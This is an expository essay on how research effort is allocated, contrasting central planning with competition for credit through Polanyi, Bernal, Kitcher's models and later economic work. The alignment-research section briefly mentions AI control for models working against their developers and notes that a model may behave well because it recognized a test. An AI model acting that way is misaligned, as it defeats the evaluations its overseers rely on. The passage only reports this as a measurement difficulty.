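# Central planning and competition for credit in the allocation of research effort

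## What does it mean to plan research, or to leave it to competition for credit?

The allocation of research effort is how a field's researchers, money and equipment are divided among the problems it could work on. Since the 1930s, most argument about it has been about two arrangements. Under planning, somebody in authority decides which problems matter most and assigns people to them. Under competition for credit, researchers choose their own problems and compete for recognition from other researchers. Real systems of science mix the two. A university lets a professor choose her subject, a ministry funds a programme on one disease, and a company tells its chemists what to make.

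### Credit, prices and planners

Credit is the recognition a researcher gets from peers for a result, and the jobs, grants and standing that follow. Most of it goes to whoever publishes first, and the amount depends on how highly peers rate the result. The credit market is the decentralized arrangement in which researchers choose their own problems, partly for the credit they expect and partly because of their curiosity, their training and the equipment they already have.

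Competition for credit is a market only by analogy, because nothing in it has a price. When a town has too few plumbers, households there offer more for the work, and some plumbers elsewhere hear of it and move. Plumbers learn from the wage where they are scarce, and it also rewards them for moving. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described these two roles of prices in *The Republic of Science* (1962) and observed that scientists manage without prices. They adjust to one another's published results, and the professional standards of their field motivate them.

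A price cannot easily form because nobody buys the product. Anyone can use a published finding for free, so the people who would gain from solving a neglected problem have no way to bid for a solution. Salaries seldom vary with how crowded a problem is. Credit does respond to crowding in one way. When fifty groups pursue the same result, each has a small chance of being first, and a researcher who notices this may choose another problem. The philosopher Philip Kitcher later built a model on this effect. But peers do not rate a result more highly because few people were trying for it. The closest thing Polanyi found to an exchange rate between branches of science was a common standard of merit. He argued that if journals in one branch accepted much weaker papers than journals elsewhere, too much effort would flow into that branch.

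The market comparison has another weakness. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, finds an unresolved tension in Polanyi between science as a traditional community and science as an intellectual marketplace. The difference matters for credit because buyers in a market each decide what a thing is worth to them, whereas in a community the established members largely decide what counts as good work, and a newcomer who wants a job has to satisfy them.

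The usual benchmark for how well competition for credit distributes researchers is the ideal planner, an imagined authority that knows each approach's chances and assigns researchers to maximize the field's chance of success. Suppose a field has twenty researchers and two ways of attacking its main problem, and everyone agrees on which is more likely to work. Left to themselves, all twenty may choose that one. The planner considers how much the twentieth person adds to a method that nineteen are already pursuing and, if the answer is very little, assigns a few people to the weaker method in case the stronger one fails.

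No such planner exists. Actual planners are funders, agencies or research leads with limited knowledge and interests of their own. Some of what they don't know is private information, meaning what a researcher knows about a problem or their own abilities that a planner cannot readily learn. A programme officer can read a proposal, but she will have trouble discovering that the applicant has lost faith in the method. Planners may also have other aims, as when a ministry wants results before the next budget or a foundation's staff want their earlier choices to look wise. A case for direction therefore has to do more than show that researchers fall short of the ideal planner. It also has to estimate how far the funder falls short.

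### Degrees of steering

Steering is any attempt by a funder or manager to change what researchers work on. A good measure of its strength is what a researcher loses by saying no.

The least directive way to support research is to fund people without conditions. Polanyi recalled that Manchester University gave its chair of physics in turn to Schuster, Rutherford, W. L. Bragg and Blackett, who worked respectively on spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. The university looked for the most eminent physicist it could attract, and the research subject depended on who was appointed. Such appointments change the direction of a field without anyone having to change a plan.

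A funder has somewhat more influence when it chooses among proposals that researchers wrote themselves. For example, a biologist submits her own project to the US National Science Foundation, other biologists rate it, and the agency decides whether to fund it. Applicants learn what referees like, and some begin to tailor their proposals to those preferences.

Extra money for listed topics goes a step further, because the funder has to choose the topics. British officials edged towards this in 1945, when the University Grants Committee, which advised on public money for universities, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and thought the result vague and trivial. One recommendation was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but no one at Manchester, where he held a chair of chemistry, ever mentioned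 it to him.

A stronger way to plan research is to make funding conditional on the topic. Funders now commonly do this through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for projects on topics they have listed. A researcher with a better idea that is not on the list cannot get money from that call. An older method is to hire people into a research team with a fixed problem. The Society for Freedom in Science (1953), a British group that campaigned against planned research, accepted such posts as legitimate. In its view, people who joined a team voluntarily could not expect the university to keep employing them if they left the team to work independently.

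In the strongest form of planning, an employer assigns researchers their tasks. A company does this when it moves its chemists from dyes to explosives, and the Soviet state did it on a national scale with its industrial research institutes.

Steering becomes override when researchers drop the agenda they judge best for one that the funder or lead prefers. An agenda is a line of research with its own problem, method and theory of why solving the problem would help. The same way of directing research can steer one researcher and override another. A bonus for listed topics draws mainly people who were nearly indifferent, and someone who thinks the topic is a mistake can refuse it and still apply for ordinary money. Override usually begins when funding is conditional on the topic, and its extent depends on what other funding is available. If a field has ten funders, one funder's call mostly attracts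 people who already believe in its topic, but if there is only one funder, researchers who disagree must comply or leave. Assignment overrides every employee who disagrees with it, though a person who took the job because they shared the lead's agenda has given up nothing.

The Society for Freedom in Science reasoned similarly. It held that team posts were harmless as long as scientists could find other kinds of post, and that they would infringe freedom only if universities usually required new scientific staff to join a team.

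### Bernal and the case for planned science

The modern dispute over planning research took shape in Britain, and Soviet visitors did much to start it. In the summer of 1931, during the Depression, Moscow sent a delegation to the Second International Congress of the History of Science and Technology in London. One delegate, Rubinstein (1931), reported in *Relations of Science, Technology, and Economics Under Capitalism* that his country had essentially finished debating whether science could be planned. He wrote that all industrial research there followed "a single summary plan", which a department of the Supreme Council of National Economy drew up with help from the institutes and prominent specialists. By his figures, the number of industrial research institutes grew from 24 in 1928 to 72 in 1930, and spending on them rose from 12 million roubles in 1925–26 to about 250 million. These figures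 come from a government delegate and measure only what the state put in. They suggest that a determined state can expand research very quickly, but they are no evidence that the plan picked good problems.

The physicist and X-ray crystallographer John Desmond Bernal attended the congress (Tribune, *When Science Met Socialism*, 2020). He became the best-known figure in what Clarke (2022) describes as the loosely associated "social relations of science" movement, whose other leading members included the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the zoologist Lancelot Hogben. Its members wanted the public to consciously organize scientific research to serve public welfare, and many of them argued from a socialist position.

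Bernal published his book *The Social Function of Science* in January 1939, a year after setting out its core argument in an essay of the same title, Bernal (1938). He argued that hunger, much disease and long hours of drudgery already had technical remedies and continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. Other evils that people thought incurable would, he thought, probably yield to a serious, well-funded scientific effort, so a society that underfunded useful research was not far from starving people. Defenders of free choice have most trouble with his claim that science unaware of its social importance becomes a tool of whatever forces are strongest at the time. If he was right, leaving research alone lets those forces direct it.

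*In Retrospect* (Pielke, 2014), a reassessment of Bernal's book for its 75th anniversary, credits him with the first estimates of a government's total spending on science. It also explains why the book gave offence. Bernal made usefulness the central objective of science, opposing the ideal of "pure" science that keeps its distance from public affairs. He tied this objective to a centrally planned society, and saw the Soviet Union as the one state that was realizing the proper function of science.

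It is less clear how much direction Bernal wanted inside the laboratory. He wrote of scientists at work that "Not orders, but advice, determine action", and described them as collaborating willingly, without a superior to force them. He also expected science to produce unpredictable changes in technique. Polanyi, who used the term "mutual adjustment" for the way scientists respond to each other's published results, could have accepted much of this. They disagreed about whether society can set the purpose of research. The claim that it can goes beyond anything assumed in the ideal planner, who takes the field's goal as given and only asks how to distribute researchers to reach it. A reader may think Bernal wrong about the purposes of science and still suspect that too many researchers crowd onto the same few approaches.

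### The Society for Freedom in Science

Polanyi had heard the argument before Bernal published it. Hartl recounts in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* that in 1935 Polanyi talked with the Soviet leader Nikolai Bukharin, who told him that science ultimately serves practical and economic needs and that research for its own sake was a futile idea. Polanyi later considered the conversation one of the decisive episodes of his intellectual life.

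Over the next few years British opinion seemed to be moving toward Bukharin's view. In August 1938 the British Association for the Advancement of Science founded a division for the social and international relations of science, which Polanyi took as a sign of a wish to guide research deliberately. In January 1943 the Association of Scientific Workers filled a large hall in London and resolved that scientists would no longer conduct research as an end in itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek complained in *Planning, Science and Freedom* (*Nature*, 1941) that scientists and engineers supported and even led the wider movement for economic planning, and that almost the only opposition came from a small group of economists.

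The organized reply came from biologists and chemists. In 1939 Polanyi and the Oxford zoologist John Baker independently published criticisms of Bernal's book. Baker wrote to 49 scientists in 1940 to propose a society, and early in 1941 he, Polanyi and the botanist Arthur Tansley drafted its statement of beliefs. Members of the Society for Freedom in Science had to agree to five propositions, among them that university scientists should be free to choose their own problems within their subjects and to work alone or together as they preferred. The statement was not absolute, since it described controlled teamwork as "essential for some problems". By the Society's own account, *Nature* refused to print the statement, and for some time members circulated typescripts.

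After the war, opinion turned against planning. The Society's speakers met almost no challenge at a meeting of the British Association's division in December 1945, and news from the Soviet Union completed the shift. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by politicians, had driven genetics out of Soviet science on the ground that it contradicted official doctrine. His opponent Nikolai Vavilov, a leading geneticist, went to prison and probably died there. Opponents of planning have cited the case ever since.

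The Lysenko affair is weaker evidence against planning research than opponents of planning supposed. Besides choosing topics, Lysenko's patrons decided which theory was true and punished people who disagreed. The Society for Freedom in Science itself, in its pamphlet, blamed a system that let politicians choose who filled every scientific post. The affair is strong evidence against giving one authority control of all posts and all answers, but we can learn little from it about a foundation that offers extra money for malaria research and leaves the findings to the researchers.

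In 1962 Polanyi wrote that the British movements for guiding science had all petered out, but he excluded the large amount of work in industrial and government laboratories, where managers assign most of the tasks. Bernal's central demand persisted after the movement faded. Pielke opens with a conservative US senator who in 2011 wanted the National Science Foundation to concentrate on research that would improve lives and create jobs, and traces the idea directly to Bernal, a communist crystallographer.

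### Alignment research

The same choice now applies to alignment research, a young field that works on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, especially as the systems become more capable. Its researchers disagree about what to work on because the systems that worry them most do not yet exist, and each agenda rests on a guess about how such systems will go wrong. Some researchers try to read a model's internal computations (interpretability). Others look for ways people can supervise work too difficult for them to check unaided (scalable oversight), or design safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its developers (AI control). Still others study the mathematics of goal-directed agents. The field has no agreed measure for ranking the results. A model that behaves well in a test may have recognized the test, and there is no common unit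 for comparing an advance in interpretability with one in control. This is a problem for competition for credit, because Polanyi claimed it would produce good results only to the extent that scientific opinion judges merit and prospects well.

The field's money also comes from few sources. Large AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ many of the researchers and can assign them tasks. Others work in universities, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or non-profits such as Redwood Research. Much of the philanthropic money for the non-profit work has come from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

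## How far does credit-seeking fall short of an ideal planner?

Whether a funder should redirect a field depends partly on how much the field loses when researchers choose their own projects. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate that loss by comparing how competition for credit allocates researchers with how an ideal planner would. Most start from the model in Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

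Kitcher told a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at structures and build models of them. They all agree that crystallography gives any one of them the better chance, so they all choose it, and they never find the answer because only model-building would have worked on this molecule. Each chemist's choice was reasonable, but putting everyone on the same method was a poor bet for the group.

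Kitcher thought geology had been lucky to escape something similar. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations indicated that no force could move the continents, and only a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought geology was better off for their persistence, even if it was unreasonable given the evidence of the time.

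### Marginal and average returns

In the model, N researchers divide themselves between two methods. Each method has a success function, which gives the chance that the method produces the answer when n people work on it. The chance is zero when nobody works on the method, rises with each person who joins, and levels off at a ceiling that more effort cannot raise. The simplest version is

P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

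where p is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. On this curve the first person adds the most and each later one adds a little less. Kitcher also assumed that everybody knows both functions, that people can recognize a correct answer when they see one, and that the two methods cannot both succeed. Because of the last assumption, the field's chance of success is simply the sum of the two methods' chances.

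The ideal planner looks at each method's marginal return, which is what one more researcher adds to its chance of success. If the next person would add more to one method than to the other, the planner sends them there, and the best division is the one at which the marginal returns are equal. For two methods with ceilings p₁ and p₂ and the same k, setting p₁ke^(−kn) equal to p₂ke^(−k(N−n)) and taking logarithms gives

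n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

as the number of people on the stronger method. The weaker method deserves some staff whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. A large field should therefore hedge more readily than a small one, and so should a field whose methods respond quickly or look about equally good.

Credit-seekers instead compare methods by their average return. Kitcher imagined a second nation of chemists who care only about winning the prize for the discovery. Everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to win, so a researcher's own chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. This is the method's average return. Each person who joins makes the method more likely to succeed but also adds a competitor for the prize. Researchers switch methods until nobody can do better by moving, which happens when the average returns are about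 equal.

Suppose a field has 60 researchers and two methods, A and B. Exactly one of them can succeed, and the chance that it is A is 0.7. The success functions are

P_A(n) = 0.7(1 − e^(−0.05n))

P_B(m) = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.05m))

These curves describe a field in which each researcher who is working on the right method has about a 5 per cent chance of finding the answer, independently of the others. The results are:

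| How researchers divide | On A | On B | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the likelier method | 60 | 0 | 0.665 |
| Credit-seekers | 52 | 8 | 0.747 |
| Ideal planner | 38 | 22 | 0.795 |

Planning adds 13 percentage points to what the field would achieve if everyone took the method more likely to succeed. Competition for credit adds 8, or roughly three fifths as much.

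Under the planner's division, each person on A has a 1.6 per cent chance of the prize and each person on B has 0.9 per cent. A credit-seeker who moves from B to A raises their own chance to 1.5 per cent, and the field loses almost nothing. Others follow for the same reason, and the field's losses grow. By the time 52 people are on A, the last of them has a 1.25 per cent chance of the prize but adds only 0.27 percentage points to the field's chance of success. The rest of that person's chance is taken from colleagues who would have found the answer anyway. The eighth person on B has almost the same chance of the prize, but more than four fifths of it is success that the field would not otherwise have had.

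Credit is worth the same to a researcher whether they beat a rival by a week or find something nobody else would have found. With 52 researchers on A and 8 on B, one person moving from A to B would raise the field's chance of success by 0.7 percentage points, but it would cut that person's own chance of the prize by about 0.04 percentage points, so nobody moves.

The size of the loss depends heavily on k. If k were 0.2, sixty people would be nearly enough to exhaust both methods, and credit-seekers would divide 43 to 17 and reach 0.990 against the planner's 0.998. If k were 0.02, credit-seekers would all choose A and miss the benefit of dividing, but that benefit would be small (0.497 for the planner against 0.489). The loss is serious in the middle case, where the field has enough people to make a second method worthwhile but too few to exhaust both.

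Kitcher gave a shorter formula for where credit-seekers settle, p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), and used it to show that they can come very close to the planner when the methods are about equally promising. The formula holds only when k is large. In the worked example it would put 42 people on A, which is ten too few, and the calculated loss would nearly disappear.

### When a method needs a critical mass

Some methods accomplish little until several people are working on them. Kitcher used a second, S-shaped curve for these, and it changes what can go wrong. Keep the 60 researchers and the ceilings of 0.7 and 0.3, but suppose that fifteen people exhaust either method and that the first few make slow progress:

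P(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/15)/225, up to n = 15

A planner would put at least fifteen people on each method, which makes the field certain to succeed. But if everybody starts on A, each person has a 1.17 per cent chance of the prize, and a lone researcher who switched to B would have a 0.38 per cent chance. Nobody switches, so the field's chance of success stays at 70 per cent.

Kitcher's remedy was "a certain amount of local autocracy", in which a laboratory director's group moves when the director does. With these numbers a group of four is enough. Each member would have a 1.3 per cent chance on B, which is better than if they stayed on A. Other researchers would then follow one by one until 42 were on A and 18 on B, a division as good as the planner's. A funder could get the same result by paying for the first four people, without intervening further.

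Crowds can also make a method more attractive. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that Kitcher's researchers spread out only because they all accept one standard for which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Many fields contain rival schools, each with its own techniques and conferences, and a larger school can give more recognition for the same result. When it does, competition for credit no longer pushes researchers away from crowded methods. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) cites earlier work by the economists Brock and Durlauf, who found that a field can become locked in to an inferior theory when theories become more attractive as more scientists adopt them. The first row of the table fits such a field better than the second.

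### How large the loss can get

The worked example uses one set of numbers, and others could give a larger loss. In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) proves a limit on the loss for a simpler kind of search. One of several boxes contains a prize. Each of N searchers opens one box, they all have the same beliefs about where the prize is, and those who open the right box split the prize equally. In an equilibrium, no searcher expects to gain by being the only one to switch boxes. The planner's chance of finding the prize is at most 2 − 1/N times the chance in the worst equilibrium. Economists call the ratio of these two chances the price of anarchy, and Nakajima credits the bound to Gairing (2009).

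The proof starts by matching each searcher to a different box that the planner would open. Switching to an empty box would bring its whole chance of holding the prize, and switching to a box others have chosen would bring at least one Nth of that chance. Added together, these potential winnings are at least the planner's chance of success minus (1 − 1/N) times the group's present chance. In equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the searchers' present winnings, which add up to the group's present chance of success, must be at least as large as that sum. Rearranging gives the bound.

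In the worst case, one box has a one-half chance of holding the prize, and N others have a chance of 1/(2N) each. If all N searchers open the first box, each expects 1/(2N) of the prize, the same as any other box offers, so nobody has a reason to switch. With 60 searchers, the group succeeds half the time, whereas a planner would succeed 99 per cent of the time.

One visit settles a box, whereas many people can usefully work on the same method in Kitcher's model, but a similar argument still holds there when returns diminish. If the planner moves someone to a less crowded method, they add no more success there than the average return they would get by moving on their own. In equilibrium, that return is no more than they already expect. Summed over everyone moved, the gain cannot exceed the success that credit-seekers already achieve, so planning can at most double it. In the worked example,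 planning multiplies success by only 1.07. The bound limits the worst case, but a funder can learn little from it about the likely loss in a particular field.

How far competition falls short of the planner depends on whether searchers share the same beliefs. In Nakajima's example, eight searchers look for a prize hidden in one of sixteen boxes, and each receives a private clue that is right 20 per cent of the time. If all eight follow their own clues, the group finds the prize 83 per cent of the time, close to the planner's 86 per cent. If they first pool the clues and then compete with identical beliefs, each choosing a box at random with the same probabilities, success falls to 60 per cent. If they all follow the best pooled guess, it falls to 38 per cent. The advantage of private clues shrinks as searchers become more likely to copy a common source, and once each has about a 79 per cent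 chance of copying, pooling and competing does better.

*Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) reports the philosopher Alvin Goldman's similar observation that scientists who disagree about a method's chances may spread out across methods even if none of them cares about credit. In the worked example, everyone agrees that A has a 0.7 chance of success. Where researchers disagree for independent reasons, the example probably overstates what is lost by letting them choose for themselves.

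### Changing what earns credit

Credit-seekers crowd because of how they share credit, so a different way of awarding it might spread them better. The existing practice, known as the priority rule, credits only whoever is first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a device for distributing resources among research programmes to society's greatest benefit. A second determination of the same structure is worth little, and a scheme that also credited runners-up would attract people into producing one.

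His argument takes the competing programmes as given. According to *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, he also assumes that returns fall as work proceeds, because scientists tend to answer the easy and interesting questions first. Under those conditions the priority rule distributes labour better than less extreme rewards, and in some cases it is optimal. It does not remove the crowding in the worked example, where the equal shares are each person's chance of being first, so the figure of 0.747 is already the result under the priority rule.

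In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2011) modeled researchers who choose among projects and compete for credit with others who choose the same one. When credit is proportional to a project's importance and divided equally among researchers, they generally distribute themselves poorly across projects. People often complain that some questions, or some researchers, get more credit than they deserve, but Kleinberg and Oren showed that either kind of unfairness can correct the distribution.

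Both corrections work in the 60-person example. If peers gave about 1.7 times as much credit for finding the answer by method B, expected credit would be about the same on both methods at the planner's division of 38 and 22, and nobody would want to switch. The other correction keeps credit equal for the two methods but ranks the researchers by fame and gives all the credit to the most famous person who finds the answer. A newcomer at the bottom of the ranking then gets credit only if nobody above them succeeds, so their chance of credit is exactly what they add to the field's chance of finding the answer. Each newcomer therefore does best by choosing the method the planner would choose for them, and the field again settles at 38 and 22. This makes credit very unequal among people of equal ability, since the most famous researcher has a 3.4 per cent chance of getting it and the least famous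 has about 0.5 per cent.

Neither correction is easy to apply on purpose. To choose 1.7 rather than 1.2 or 3, someone must know both success functions. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, note that Kleinberg and Oren also found cases in which no adjustment of credit produces the best distribution. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, mention that when researchers differ in ability and each choose one task, the right rewards exist but are NP-hard to find. No known method can reliably find them quickly when there are many researchers and tasks.

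Nakajima proposes a rule that needs less knowledge, under which a searcher is paid only if nobody else found the prize. When there are at least as many boxes as searchers, and every box has some chance of holding the prize, every equilibrium in which searchers make definite choices is as good as the planner's division. He gives no such guarantee for searchers who choose at random. Two laboratories that reached the same result in the same month would also both have a reason to falsely report that only one had, and Nakajima concedes that collusion, side payments and disputes over attribution could make such a contract difficult in practice.

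### Time and partial results

The models so far cover whether a field succeeds but not how soon. Bergstrom and colleagues added time in a model where scientists decide whether to leave their everyday work and race to solve one big problem. Each entrant incurs a fixed cost and gives up the value of the work they set aside. The time a scientist needs is random, and on average shorter for those with more "scientific capital", a single measure of ability, equipment, money and contacts. The first to finish wins a prize. Society receives a stream of benefits from the day the problem is solved and values later benefits less.

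In one example, Alice has 10 units of scientific capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The prize is worth 20 and entry costs 4. Alice and Bob enter. Bob expects to gain 1 after his costs, while Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. In general, the most likely outcome is that the strongest scientists enter and the rest continue their usual research.

A scientist deciding whether to enter considers their chance of being first, while society cares about how much sooner the answer will arrive. That gain is always smaller than the entrant's chance of winning would suggest, because part of that chance comes at other entrants' expense. If the prize and costs matched what the problem is worth to society, too many scientists would therefore tend to enter, for the same reason that they crowd onto method A. But peers may value a problem less than society does, and then too few enter.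 A funder cannot tell from the model alone whether a given field has too many entrants or too few.

Competition for credit can also cause delay when researchers hide their findings. Banerjee and colleagues studied projects in which nobody can start a step without knowing the solution to the previous one. Whoever publishes a step's solution first gets the credit for it. A researcher who has solved the first step can publish at once and get the credit, or keep the solution secret and start on the second step while rivals still work on the first.

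When two equally able researchers work on a project whose second step takes twice as long on average as the first, both do best to publish the first step immediately if it earns more than a quarter of the credit for the second, and to wait if it earns less. More generally, credit in proportion to difficulty always makes immediate publication an equilibrium, and when the steps form a single line, approximately proportional credit is enough. If n equal researchers publish every step of a project with m steps, each of which would take one researcher one unit of time, they need m/n units on average. If only the last step earns credit, everyone works in secret, and for long projects the expected time grows in proportion to m however many people join.

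These results assume that everyone stays with the project until the end, and that the better researchers are better by the same factor at every step. Bergstrom and colleagues dropped the first assumption and found a case in which publishing partial results slows the work. In their example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to explain how a bacterium moved from songbirds to poultry. The first stage, genome sequencing, earns twice as much credit as the second, biochemistry, which also has a higher entry cost. If they publish after each stage, Elton leaves after the first, because he is the weaker competitor and the second is no longer worth entering. If they can publish only the complete solution, he stays, and the expected time to the answer falls from about 2.4 units to 2.3.

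Bergstrom and colleagues calculate that society is better off overall without partial publication, at 55.28 against 51.03 in their units of welfare. This result looks fragile because, with their parameters, the faster solution is worth only about one extra unit to society, and Elton's additional time and outlay outweigh that gain. The example does establish that early credit for easy steps can pull people away from hard ones, so a funder who rewards partial progress should pay properly for the difficult later stages.

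### What the benchmark is for

The gap between credit-seeking researchers and an ideal planner is the most that steering could gain. In the worked example, it is about five percentage points of success. Seventy credit-seekers, dividing themselves 58 to 12, do as well as sixty researchers under perfect direction, so a funder with enough money could match the best possible planning by hiring about ten more researchers.

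By the same arithmetic, a planner who knew every probability exactly would still do worse than credit-seekers left alone if assigning people to methods drove nine of the sixty out of the field, or made all sixty about 15 per cent less productive. If the planner were mistaken about the probabilities, even smaller losses would be enough.

Kitcher gave his imaginary ruler an "unerring eye" for the merits of theories and complete control of the scientific workforce. He defended exact probabilities as an idealization of scientists' rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method. Some funders have that sense too. They may notice that 52 people on one method is too many, but they are unlikely to know whether the right number is 38 or 45. Viola separates the question of which distribution is best from how a community could reach it, and points out that training and hiring, as well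 as individual ambition, influence the outcome. The planner's division answers only the first question, and does not show that any real funder or manager could achieve that division.

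## How does science coordinate itself, according to Polanyi?

Kitcher's model gives the best division of researchers between two known methods. Scientists seldom know all their options in advance, because the methods available to a field next year depend on what somebody discovers this year. Polanyi built his 1962 essay on this difficulty. He wanted to explain how thousands of scientists who choose their own problems produce work that fits together, and to show that nobody could do better by directing them.

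### The jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi contrasted scientists with groups whose work needs no coordination. Women shelling peas together would shell just as many in separate rooms, and a chess team would win just as many games if its members were isolated from each other. Isolated scientists could work for a while on the problems everybody already knew about, but they would then run out, because worthwhile new problems arise from other people's results. Polanyi concluded that scientists who seem to work independently are in fact cooperating closely.

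He then imagined helpers who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. Dividing the pieces equally among them would fail, because few pieces in any one lot would fit each other. For example, a puzzle of 25 by 40 pieces has 1,935 joins between neighbouring pieces. If ten helpers each took 100 pieces at random, only about 190 of those joins would have both pieces in the same lot. Giving every helper a complete set would be little better, since Polanyi thought such a team would hardly surpass its best member. The helpers do far better if they assemble one puzzle in sight of each other. Each watches one stretch of the finished part and one lot of loose pieces, and when somebody fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible.

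This is what Polanyi meant by mutual adjustment. Nobody knows the finished picture, so the group can only advance step by step, and it advances best when the person most competent to take each step decides on it. A supervisor who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could notice. He thought the same was true of science, with published results as the pieces already in place, and he claimed that directing scientists from the centre would almost halt progress.

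Polanyi borrowed Adam Smith's phrase "invisible hand" for this process, but he saw the market as a special case of mutual adjustment, rather than science as a kind of market. Buyers and sellers adjust to each other by responding to prices, while scientists do so by responding to publications. Science's lack of prices is therefore not necessarily a defect, since scientists may coordinate perfectly well without them.

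### How scientists choose problems

Unlike a helper at the puzzle, who only has to find a piece that fits, a scientist has to decide which problem deserves several years of work. Polanyi thought each scientist should look for a problem that is neither too easy, which would waste some of their ability, nor too hard, which would waste all of it. The right problem is usually the one that excites them most, and they should pursue it even if this leaves some of their equipment or assistants idle. This part of the choice depends on private information, because other people can only guess what will fully engage a particular scientist.

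Scientists use their profession's standards of merit to decide which problems are important. Polanyi grouped these standards under three headings. A contribution must be plausible, or journals would fill with the work of cranks and frauds. It must have scientific value, which depends on its accuracy, its importance to the wider system of knowledge and the interest of its subject. Physics, for example, studies dull objects but is accurate and has wide theoretical scope, while biology is less exact but studies living things. A contribution should also be original, which Polanyi measured by how much it surprises other scientists. He admired the discovery of Neptune for its daring, although it had no great systematic importance.

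Scientists may reject a paper as implausible despite its evidence. In June 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments suggesting that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could transfer up to a hundred electron volts of energy. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi consulted could find no fault in the experiments, but none of them believed the result or bothered to repeat it, and he thought they had missed nothing.

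Judging research by its plausibility and scientific value rewards conformity, while judging it by its originality rewards dissent. Polanyi considered this tension essential. Physicists took eleven years to fully accept the quantum theory that Max Planck proposed in 1900, yet about thirty years later they ranked him close to Newton.

### Rule by scientific opinion

Polanyi argued that scientists can share one standard, even though each understands only a small part of science, because each can judge the specialties next to their own. An astronomer can assess some physics, a physicist some chemistry and a chemist some medicine, and these overlapping areas of competence form chains across the whole of science. Each scientist accepts the judgement of distant colleagues at second hand, through the people in between, so no single scientist holds the whole of scientific opinion.

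Polanyi believed the chains produce uniform standards from astronomy to medicine, but he gave no measurements to show this, and small differences between neighbours can add up. If each of twenty successive specialties accepted papers 5 per cent weaker than the one before, the standard at one end would be more than two and a half times the standard at the other. The chains can also break. Hartl notes that Polanyi thought scientific authority would collapse if rival schools of thought divided science, as they already divide many fields.

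According to Polanyi, scientific opinion has great power where it is united. It decides who gets university posts that allow independent research. Its referees keep work they consider unsound out of journals, and its reviewers can make or ruin a textbook. It also controls what schools teach, and its representatives attack newspaper articles that contradict it. Without such discipline, he wrote, research stagnates, people gain reputations for trivial work, and politicians and businesses interfere with appointments and grants.

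Polanyi defended strong authority over scientists and objected only to authority from outside or above them. Established scientists judge one another, and none has a superior. Senior figures have more influence than junior ones, but he considered the relation mutual. Hartl adds that Polanyi wanted professors to keep their posts until retirement, as judges do, so that nobody could influence them by threatening dismissal.

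He applied the same principle to money. He thought funders should cut support where it yields little work of merit and move it to the "growing points" of science, where more money can be expected to produce better work. It made no difference to him whether the money was public or private, or came from few sources or many, if each grant followed scientific opinion. Fehér's *Science and Liberalism* quotes his defence of state funding, in which he pointed out that the King appoints and pays the judges, but they remain independent as long as the King is under the law.

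The number of funders probably matters. Polanyi conceded that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work of great merit, and thought science had to accept the risk. This happened to his own theory of adsorption, the way gases stick to surfaces, which other scientists rejected and which later proved correct. Hartl reports that Polanyi did not complain. Someone in that position needs a funder who disagrees with the majority, and having more funders helps only if they don't all follow the same opinion.

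### The evidence from British universities

Polanyi's main evidence that planners cannot improve on this system was the Royal Society's failed attempt in 1945–46 to list neglected subjects. In its request to the Society, signed by the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, the University Grants Committee raised the same problem as the models of credit-seeking. Universities seemed to fill posts according to fashion, so some important subjects received less effort than lesser ones, and nobody coordinated the rare subjects that only a few places needed to study. The Royal Society agreed that existing arrangements were "haphazard" and asked its committees for lists, which it expected to renew regularly.

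Polanyi objected from the start. He wrote to Sir Alfred Egerton, one of the Society's secretaries, that universities' habit of hiring the most eminent candidate was already the best safeguard, and gave the Manchester physics chair as an example. Several committee chairmen came to agree with him, though others still feared that this habit would lead too many people into fashionable subjects. Darwin found the committees' reports "rather disappointing". A year after the process began, the Society sent the universities a letter recommending seven new schools of research, but it did not explain how they should relate to existing work. Polanyi could find almost no effect.

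Polanyi concluded the Royal Society had shown that a central authority could not effectively improve on the spontaneous growth of science. He compared this to physics, where major principles often rest on showing that something is impossible.

The episode cannot support that conclusion, because the committees had no money or posts to offer and universities could ignore their letter without penalty. The committees could only advise, and the failure of their advice tells us little about a funder who pays for a new chair. Polanyi was also an opponent of the effort. He told the chemistry committee's chairman that he would not support its recommendations, and he described the debate among the chairmen as inconclusive. The Society did not regard the question as closed, either. In 1961 it set up a committee to plan more generous support for biology, which the science writer John Maddox cited as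 an example of moderate planning (Aronova 2012, *The Congress for Cultural Freedom, Minerva*).

If Polanyi's low opinion of the chemistry list was fair, even eminent chemists had trouble naming the neglected parts of their own subject. That should still worry funders, because anyone who writes an RFP has to do the same job, often with less expertise.

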